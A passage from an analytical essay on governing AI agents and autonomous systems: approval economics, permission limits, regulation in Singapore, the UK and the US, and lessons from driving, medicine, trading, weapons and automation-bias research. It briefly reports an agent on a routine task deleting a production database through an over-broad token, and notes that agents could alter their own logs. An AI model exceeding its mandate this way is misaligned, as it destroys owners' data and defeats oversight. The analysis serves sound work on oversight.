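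Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. An awkward email counts the same as a deleted database in that total. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test the result before relying on it, whereas a lender can't test a loan offer in this way before sending it.

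These figures are from late 2025 and early 2026, and users have probably given agents more freedom since. In a later engineering post, Anthropic reports that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026 the company began making "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode, software screens the agent's actions, and users get far fewer prompts. In tests, people caught a disguised dangerous command only 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode caught 89 per cent. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still misses 11 per cent.

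Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should instead ensure that people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in what the law requires. But its case is strong for small actions, as a simple calculation shows.

### When approval is worth the cost

Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a wrong action that goes ahead, and *R* the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is *p·L*. With review, the total expected cost is

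*p*·(1 − *c*)·*L* + *R*

Review is therefore worthwhile when

*p·c·L* > *R*

Suppose 1 per cent of actions are wrong, reviewers catch 60 per cent of those, and each review takes someone a few minutes and costs $2.

| Loss if the action is wrong | Expected saving from review | Cost of review | Require approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.30 | $2 | No |
| $333 | $2.00 | $2 | Break-even |
| $10,000 | $60.00 | $2 | Yes |

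The break-even point depends heavily on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 per cent, it rises to about $1,470. An action that could lose $1,000 then falls below that point, although it is just as dangerous as before, so it needs a better reviewer or another kind of limit. Requiring approval for every $50 purchase can also make matters worse if it tires reviewers and makes them less likely to catch a $10,000 mistake.

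The loss *L* should reflect the worst the agent can plausibly do with the access it has. At PocketOS, the agent's mandate was a routine task in a test environment, but its permission extended to the production database, so the possible loss was the whole database. An estimate based only on the mandate would have put *L* close to zero.

Reversibility changes the answer too. Suppose a wrong deletion would cost $10,000, but the host keeps deleted data for 48 hours and restoring it costs $20. If the owner notices in time in 98 per cent of cases, the expected loss from a wrong deletion is

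0.98 × $20 + 0.02 × $10,000 = $219.60

Review would then save only $1.32 on average, so the delay can replace the approval. But if the owner notices only 90 per cent of the time, the expected loss is $1,018 and review saves about $6.11, so approval is worthwhile again. Being able to undo an action is of little use if nobody notices the mistake before time runs out.

The formula also omits other people's losses unless someone adds them. Suppose the lender's agent could send an applicant's medical bills to the wrong address, which would cost the lender $100 and the applicant $2,000. If the lender counts only its own loss, reviewing such an email saves $0.60 on average, too little for the lender to bother. If it includes the applicant's loss, review saves $12.60. A law that makes the lender compensate the applicant in full gives it a financial reason to count both losses. For harms that money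 can't repair, such as a serious injury, it would be better to forbid the action or always require approval than to argue about the value of *L*.

Finally, the formula treats each action separately. If a fraudster tricks an agent into making 200 payments of $50, the loss is $10,000, yet no single payment would justify a review. A limit on the agent's total payments would catch the fraud much sooner.

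### Limits on what agents can do

An agent's permissions should be narrow and expire. For application 1182, the lender could issue a credential that opens only that file, allows one query to the credit bureau and stops working when the case closes. If the agent looked for another way to finish the job, it would have much less access to use. But limiting access this way takes effort. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools so that they can't do damage, as safe but demanding to maintain, since each new capability needs configuring. People who find this tedious may give the agent broad access to get the work done. Railway and similar hosts could help by making narrow tokens the easiest kind to create.

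Spending limits should apply to an agent's total spending as well as to single payments, and the total should include every copy of the agent. Fifty copies with a limit of $500 each can spend $25,000, which may be more than the person who approved the limit intended.

Agents also need their own identities. If the lender's agent logs in as the officer, the records can't show which of them read a file, and the lender can't withdraw the agent's access without locking out the officer. The recipient of an agent's action should be able to identify the agent and whom it is acting for. The recipient can't tell from this alone whether the action is within the mandate, but will know whom to ask.

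The systems that receive an agent's commands should keep the logs, because an agent with broad access might alter or delete its own. A useful entry records the action, the credential used and the instruction that led to the action. A reviewer can then look for cases where the agent filled a gap in its instructions, and rewrite those instructions so that the agent asks next time.

Someone must be able to stop the agent and undo what it has done. Even at Feng and colleagues' highest level of autonomy, the user has an emergency off switch, but what should happen after it is used is still an open question. If an officer stops the lender's agent after it has sent an offer but before it has released the money, the applicant may already have accepted, so the lender needs a procedure for handing half-finished cases to a person. An off switch would have been useless at PocketOS, where the deletion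 took nine seconds. A delay before fast, destructive actions become final is more practical.

### Guidance in Singapore and Britain

Singapore published the first governance framework written specifically for AI agents in January 2026. Its four parts, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), are assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including third-party agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The government updated the framework in May.

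Limiting risks in advance is the right place to start, because it addresses what the agent is permitted to do before it acts. The responsibility of end users is less straightforward, because a user can reasonably answer for the goal they set, but not for a token that a colleague created and a hosting company gave too many permissions.

In March 2026, the four British regulators that work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum published a joint paper on agents. They are the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* says one agent can come under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at the same time, which exposes gaps that sector-specific rules weren't designed to fill. Financial Institutions News reports that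 all four regulators still agree that existing law applies to agents.

Existing law can apply to each thing a personal agent does without making any single regulator responsible for the agent as a whole. If an agent reads a customer's payslips and recommends an expensive loan because the lender pays it commission, data protection law covers the payslips, consumer law covers the hidden commission, and financial regulation covers the loan broking. Each regulator can act on its own part, but the customer may not know where to complain. The four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) have since tried to coordinate. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement issued in October, explains how existing law applies to personal agents. In November the regulators wrote to ministers about their plans.

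The most detailed British guidance is the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises it. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build an agent or buy one. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time. Whether a technology company needs authorisation depends on what its agents do, even if it calls itself a technology company.

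The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities it would take on. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers and has described good and poor practice for firms.

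These are sensible questions, but the guidance leaves each bank to answer them. If one bank accepts a customer's agent and another blocks it, the customer's protection could depend on which bank they use.

### When an agent makes the payment

The FCA says it doesn't plan extra regulations for AI, because existing frameworks already deal with many of the risks. This is persuasive for agents that firms run themselves. If a lender's agent breaks a rule on affordable lending, the lender has broken it, just as if the mistake had come from an employee or a spreadsheet. New rules might only add a second set of duties for the same mistake, and could be out of date within a year.

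The argument is weaker for agents that spend a customer's money, because payment law relies on the payer's consent. Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, and banks must generally refund unauthorised payments. For many online payments, the bank must also check the payer's identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a phone, and tie the approval to a particular amount and payee.

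Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy printer ink for up to £40, and it buys a £400 printer. The existing rules would work well if the customer had to approve the amount and the shop on a phone, but the customer would then still be deciding on each purchase. If the agent can complete the payment alone, the bank receives what looks like a properly authenticated instruction. The customer can argue that they never consented to spending £400. The bank can reply that the customer gave the agent the means to pay, and that the bank couldn't have known about the £40 limit. The law doesn't clearly settle this dispute, because lawmakers assumed that the person who authenticates a payment has also chosen it.

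Existing arrangements for recurring payments solve part of the problem. A customer can authenticate once and allow later payments of varying amounts, usually to a named payee. This works for an electricity bill, but not for an agent that also chooses which shop to buy from.

American law has a similar difficulty. Under Regulation E, which protects consumers in electronic transfers, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it. This changes once the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. If a customer disputes a transfer made by an AI agent, the bank can argue that the customer gave the agent access, just as they might lend a card to a relative. The customer can argue that the rule doesn't apply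 because the agent isn't a person.

Some American banks have acted without waiting for a court to settle this. *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that they have restricted agents' access to customer accounts because they worry about unauthorised transactions and liability. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that major banks are telling customers they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it. This gives customers a reason to be careful about granting access, but they have few ways to test an agent or detect a prompt injection.

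The case for changing the payment rules seems stronger, and the FCA has moved some way towards changing them. In March it said it would consider whether agent payments need new or amended regulation (Payment Expert, *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments*, 2026). It is working on this with the Treasury as part of a wider effort to modernise payments law (Linklaters, *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*). By October it was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). This needn't contradict the promise of no extra AI regulations, since the FCA could change existing payment rules.

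The most useful change would be to let the bank see the mandate that the customer gives the agent. When the FCA commissioned a review of AI in retail finance, it expected AI to carry out decisions "within agreed parameters". If those parameters exist only in a chat between the customer and the agent, the bank can't enforce them. The customer could authenticate a limit directly with the bank, such as £40 for office supplies this week, in a form that the agent can't alter. The bank would then refuse a £400 printer, or cover the loss if it let the payment through. This would turn part of the mandate into a permission, but the agent could still buy the wrong ink within the £40 limit.

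Someone also has to bear the losses that limits don't prevent. Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might copy Britain's rules for people tricked into sending money to a fraudster. The customer's bank must reimburse most victims, up to £85,000, and the payment firm that received the money covers half. If an agent sent £10,000 to a fraudster, each firm would pay £5,000. The customer would be well protected, but the company that built the agent would pay nothing, so it would have less reason to make the agent harder to trick. Banks might also block agents to avoid large and unfamiliar losses.

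Other rules could apply to the companies that develop the models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by US Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Evaluations might catch a model that tends to take destructive shortcuts, but they wouldn't compensate anyone for a loss. Making developers liable for the harm their models do to outsiders would provide that compensation, and would give developers a reason to count other people's losses, which they can otherwise leave out of the approval formula.

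However, a model's developer can't see every token that its customers leave in their files. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor supplied the agent, and Railway supplied a token with more permissions than it needed, which PocketOS left where the agent could find it. If only the developer were liable, the other three would have less reason to fix their own part of the problem. It would be simpler for the organisation that uses an agent to compensate outsiders first, then recover a share from any supplier whose failure contributed. The car rental companies, which had chosen neither the agent nor the host, would then need to claim only from PocketOS.

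## How driving, medicine, trading and weapons rules mark the handover

Payment law has yet to adapt to AI agents, but rule-makers in driving, medicine, trading and weapons have had longer to deal with machines that act on their own. Driving rules mark most clearly when a person stops being in charge.

### The break between Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016.

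| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in briefly, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Supervises all the time |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and can reach a safe stop without help | Nothing while the system is driving |
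| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

A Level 2 car and a Level 3 car can make exactly the same movements on the same motorway, but they differ in who has to notice a stopped lorry. At Level 2 the driver has to, and so must watch the road even if the car has steered perfectly for an hour. At Level 3 the driver may look away, because the system has to notice the lorry and either deal with it or ask for help in time.

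Carmakers have a reason to blur this line, since a car that seems to drive itself is easier to sell. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, reports that Tesla has renamed its "FSD" (Full Self-Driving) system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. The new name more closely fits the United Nations rules for driver assistance, Regulation 171, under which these systems don't completely take over the driving, so "the responsibility remains with the driver".

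From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous driving" to market a vehicle to British users unless the government has listed or authorised the vehicle as able to drive itself, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). They can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", which describes one feature and doesn't suggest that the driver can stop watching the road.

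### A takeover request, step by step

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for motorways at speeds of up to 130 km/h. Under the 2023 text, a handover works like this:

1. The driver switches the system on. It starts only if the driver is belted in and available, and only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions.
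2. While it drives, the system checks that the driver could take over. It needs at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds it must ask the driver to take over.
3. The system also asks when it meets something it can't handle, such as missing lane markings or the driver's exit. Any film on the car's own screen stops. The system keeps driving.
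4. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent.
5. The driver takes hold of the wheel, and the system switches off once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors.
6. If the driver doesn't respond, the system starts to bring the car to a stop with its hazard lights on, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure it may start at once.

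The driver can also override the system at any time. When the system switches off, the car must not automatically drop to a lower level of continuous assistance, which would leave the driver unsure whether the car was still steering.

The regulation assumes that some drivers won't respond, so the system must always leave enough road to stop. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres a second, or 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the system should normally aim for, takes another 163 metres. If the car keeps its speed during the request, it must therefore ask at least 524 metres before an exit it can't handle. (Whether ten seconds is enough for someone absorbed in a film depends on how quickly people regain awareness of the road.)

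### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses the same dividing line to assign legal responsibility. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally while its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 car needs a human supervisor, so it fails the test however well it drives.

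Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the test's standard. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" when the self-driving feature is on. Under the part of the Act titled *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a user-in-charge commits no offence if the car runs a red light.

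The immunity covers only the way the car drives. A user-in-charge can still be guilty of an offence for being drunk, leaving the car somewhere illegal or not paying a toll. The immunity ends when the car has asked the user to take over and the time allowed has run out. However, the car's authorisation requires it to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and if it fails to do so, the user keeps the immunity for what results.

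A user who claims immunity in court must prove that the feature was on and that the time to take over hadn't expired. The proof will usually be in the car's data, and the company may have an interest in showing that the driver was in control, so easy access to the data is important. In *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency asks manufacturers how to download the data before it supports listing a car.

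The government can suspend or withdraw a company's authorisation after a single traffic infraction, such as running a red light, but the company isn't prosecuted for the infraction as a driver would be. The government can also suspend the authorisation on suspicion while it investigates. Under a separate 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. Cars with nobody able to take control need a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems. It is a crime to run one unless it has both authorisation and a licensed operator, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

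Most of this isn't in force yet. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had not listed any vehicle as self-driving under the 2018 law. A permit scheme for driverless passenger services started on 15 May 2026, but London's first robotaxis don't use it. Uber and the British company Wayve launched them in September with a driver ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). The cars have private hire licences, so the law requires a human driver, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*.

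### How safe a car must be first

The Act sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than that of the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that closed in September, proposes to test for this standard mainly through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The draft principles don't cover the handover back to the user, which other rules will address.

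The consultation cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, as evidence that such a standard is achievable. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. This result comes from one operator in American cities. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is unconvinced that such results will carry over to London's more complex roads. The government grants permits for driverless services, but Transport for London must consent to any in the capital, so the committee's doubts could have practical consequences.

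On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests, a device that records safety data, and continuous monitoring after launch, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) reports that the forum adopted two instruments, which may explain the different dates. One is Regulation 185, under which countries approve vehicles. The other is a parallel technical regulation that requires virtual, track and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

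### Medical software that advises and software that diagnoses

The American Medical Association (AMA) divides medical AI into three classes by how much of a doctor's work the software does. Assistive software detects something, such as a possible nodule on a scan, and leaves the doctor to interpret it. Augmentative software also analyses or measures what it finds, but a doctor still interprets the result. Autonomous software reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time.

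The AMA further divides its autonomous class into levels. At the lowest level, a doctor must act before the software's conclusion has any effect. At the highest, the software starts treatment and a doctor has to contest it to stop it, so a doctor who does nothing has in effect agreed. Levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale differ in the same way.

In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI test for an eye disease. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, without a specialist seeing the photographs first.

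In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the diagnostic software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with those of an expert centre that used more detailed images. The software detected 87.2 per cent of people with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others, exceeding the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent that the researchers had set in advance. It produced a result for about 96 per cent of patients.

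Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 have the disease. The software refers about 87 of those 100 and tells the other 13 to come back in a year. It also refers about 84 people without the disease, so nearly half of its referrals are unnecessary. Whether that is good enough depends on the alternative. Many people with diabetes don't get a yearly eye examination, and for them a test that misses 13 in 100 cases is a great improvement.

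Since 2019, the AMA's policy has been that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and insure against it. The policy isn't law, but it seems fair, because a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs has no way to catch a wrong result.

### When advice counts as a medical device

A 2016 American law exempts some advisory software from the FDA's device rules. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they needn't rely primarily on it. IDx-DR meets none of these conditions.

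The FDA's 2022 guidance generally treated software as a medical device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency relaxed this in January 2026 and now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

The change is practical, because adding poor options to a list just to satisfy a regulator would help nobody. But the software then decides that only one option is appropriate, which can be the hardest part of the case. The safeguard is the doctor's ability to check the software's reasoning. That depends on the doctor having enough time as well as on the software's design, and a doctor with two minutes per patient is in the same position as the lender's clerk.

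In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The trial excludes injections and drugs for pain and attention deficit disorder. The software checks the patient's prescription history, asks about symptoms and side effects, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. Under the launch terms, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can renew alone. The company carries malpractice insurance for the software's decisions.

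Prescription renewals are a sensible place to begin, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. But the initial review of 250 renewals gives limited reassurance, even if it finds no failures. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 250 renewals that is 1.2 per cent, so 10,000 later renewals could still include up to 120 harmful ones. Checking a sample of later renewals is therefore at least as important as reviewing the first 250.

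### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician installing new software on Knight's eight order-routing servers had missed one. That server still contained an old function, unused since 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched it on. The old function kept sending orders because it no longer registered that earlier ones had gone through.

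Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders, but its system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Reviewing each trade for ten seconds would have taken more than 11,000 hours, and most trades would have looked ordinary because the fault was visible only in the total.

People didn't stop it in time either. Before the market opened, the system sent 97 internal emails that mentioned an error, but staff didn't treat them as alerts. Engineers later tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses.

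Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. The account that collected these positions had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. At the average rate, Knight would have reached that limit in under a second, before anyone could have read an email. Its final loss was about 7 per cent of the positions, which would have been $140,000 on positions of $2 million. The real figure might have differed, but an automatic block at the limit would have prevented nearly all of the damage.

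### Limits that act before the order

The SEC had adopted a rule in 2010 to prevent this kind of loss. Under Rule 15c3-5, a broker with access to an exchange must have automatic controls that reject orders above a preset credit or capital threshold and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these limits itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

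European rules are more detailed. An EU regulation of 2017 on algorithmic trading requires firms to do the following:

- Test each algorithm away from the live market, and release it with limits on what it may trade.
- Block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume, and limit how many messages the system can send.
- Stress-test their systems every year at twice the busiest level of the past six months.
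- Monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds.
- Keep a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

In the United States, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, covers testing and shutdown mainly through guidance.

A kill function works only if someone notices the problem and knows what to switch off, and Knight's engineers spent most of the 45 minutes looking. A limit on total exposure can act before anyone notices or understands the fault, provided it runs separately from the trading program and the program can't change it. Someone has to choose that limit, however. One set far above normal trading would let a large loss through, while one that is too tight would block legitimate orders on a busy day and tempt traders to have it raised. These limits also protect only against runaway losses, not against programs that learn to keep prices high.

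### Human judgement and human control over weapons

The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2023 version of Defence Department Directive 3000.09 requires such weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and a legal review. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before use, although some defences against sudden attacks are exempt.

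"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. American diplomats have defended this at the UN, arguing that the right level of human involvement varies with the weapon and the situation. A ship facing a volley of missiles may have only seconds to respond, so requiring a sailor to approve each shot could get the crew killed. Manual control also doesn't guarantee good judgement, since a frightened soldier may aim badly.

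Critics reply that a state can hardly violate a standard that rules out no particular level. Since 2013, the campaign group Article 36 has argued for "meaningful human control", which would require more than having a person somewhere in the process. "Meaningful" is also vague, but some proposals make it more specific. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and requiring that a person be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

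Limits on time and area strongly affect how well a commander can predict what a weapon will encounter. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search 4 square kilometres for half an hour, having just confirmed that the only vehicles there are tanks. Another commander sends the same drone, with the same software, to search 400 square kilometres for twelve hours. The second commander can't know whether an ambulance will drive into the area that evening. Under the American standard, officials and commanders would judge whether the longer mission left enough room for human judgement, while under the Red Cross proposal, a treaty would require them to limit the mission's area and duration in advance.

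A treaty on autonomous weapons now looks distant. The 128 states in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The convention works by consensus, so each state effectively has a veto.

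Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. They could turn it into a binding protocol later, but a single state could block that too. Until then, general humanitarian law, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, governs these weapons.

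### Four handovers on one grid

| | Level 3 car, UK Act | Autonomous eye test | Trading algorithm | Autonomous weapon, US directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority before | Driver | Specialist who reads the images | Trader who places each order | Operator who picks each target |
| Authority after | The car, until the driver takes over | The software, for one diagnosis | The program, within its limits | The weapon, within the mission that people set |
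| Event that marks the change | The driver switches on an authorised feature | The clinic runs the test | The firm starts the program | An operator activates the weapon |
| Who answers for harm | The insurer pays first; the company answers to the regulator | The developer, under AMA policy; the law is less settled | The trading firm or its broker | Commanders, operators and the state |
| Evidence needed first | Safe and legal driving in stated conditions | A trial against expert readings | Tests away from the live market | Realistic tests and a legal review |

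The British Act is unusual because it releases the person from some responsibility when the machine takes over. A trading firm stays responsible throughout, which is simpler because the firm chose the program and usually gains from it. The weapons rules are the most troubling, because a commander is responsible for an attack without necessarily knowing its target, and outsiders can rarely examine the test results.

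### What other AI systems could borrow

A rule like the British immunity could help where people review software's decisions in name only. A lender could have to declare, for each kind of decision, whether an officer or the software decides. If it declared the software, the lender would be responsible for the result, rather than the clerk who passed it on. If it declared the officer, it would have to show that officers have the time and information to decide. As with cars, the test would be whether the system can work safely without someone ready to step in. Lenders might make false declarations, so inspectors would have to check how officers work in practice.

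Agents could also adopt the rule that a system enters a safe state when a person doesn't respond. An agent that asks an officer which income figure to use, and gets no answer, should leave the application open rather than guess. This is harder to design than a stop at the roadside, because waiting can also do harm. An applicant who needs the money by Friday to keep a flat would lose the flat if nobody handled the application until Monday. Each task therefore needs its own safe state and a deadline after which the question goes to another person.

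Trading controls are the easiest to apply to AI agents because they don't require anyone to predict how the program will fail. A company could cap the total payments an agent can make and the number of records it can delete in an hour.

Other features depend on a narrow task. Regulation 157 can list the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, and the car can check most of them. Nobody could write such a list for "process this application" or "tidy up the project", so an agent may not detect that it has left the conditions it was tested in.

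Testing a system before release depends on people being able to recognise and count its failures. A crash is obvious, and experts can read the same retinal photographs as the software, but there is no similar way to spot a wrongly refused loan. Rare failures take a lot of testing to measure, even when they are visible. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent makes a destructive mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a company would need it to complete about 30,000 representative tasks without one. If the company then replaced the underlying model, it would have to repeat much of that testing or find good evidence that the old results still applied.

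## Whether human review keeps the decision with a person

Testing can't find every failure, so organisations often have a person check a machine's output before it takes effect. The legal tests for human involvement assume that this person can tell when the machine is wrong. Researchers began studying how well people do this long before text generators existed, and the results are mixed.

### What happens when automation breaks down

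In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, many of Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts concern a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. It statistically summarizes 18 experiments in which people did a task with different degrees of automation. Onnasch and colleagues counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level or took over a later stage of the task.

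The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Onnasch and colleagues compared only rankings, using a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau). To calculate it, one takes every pair of systems and checks whether the more automated one also gave better results. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Four systems make six pairs. If five agree and one disagrees, τ is 4/6, or .67. A τ of 1 means results always improve with more automation, and −1 means they always get worse.

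| What the experiments measured | Average τ | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | .509 | 16 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −.337 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −.294 | 11 |

More automation helped while it worked, but left people less aware of the situation and less able to take over. These averages show how consistent the pattern was but don't measure its size, because a small drop in performance counts as much as a disastrous one if both are statistically significant.

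The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. The lender would cross this boundary if it showed an officer the word "decline" instead of a default score. In the experiments that crossed it, τ for performance after a breakdown was −.90. That figure seems to come from only two experiments, so the boundary is plausible but not well established.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that any of this applies to complex workplaces, because only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. In their own test with licensed nuclear operators, more automation improved awareness and made no difference to routine performance. An experiment with air traffic controllers found no effect on anything it measured. But of the studies they list with controllers, pilots or nuclear operators, only the one with controllers seems to have tested a breakdown,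 so there is little evidence about how well professionals cope with breakdowns.

Operators can often see that a machine has stopped working, but to a loan officer, a wrong recommendation looks just like a right one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. A person may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer errors.

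Employers can change how much effort each decision takes. If an officer can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the form encourages agreement. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove this difference but slow down every case.

### Better than people alone, but worse than the best alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

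People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. But the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). By the same comparison, it did worse in tasks that required choosing between set options (−0.27) and seemed to do better in creative tasks (0.19), though that gain was small enough to be due to chance.

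Much depended on who was better to begin with. One team of researchers used the same design for several tasks, two of which show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This complicates human review, since organisations often buy software because it outperforms their staff.

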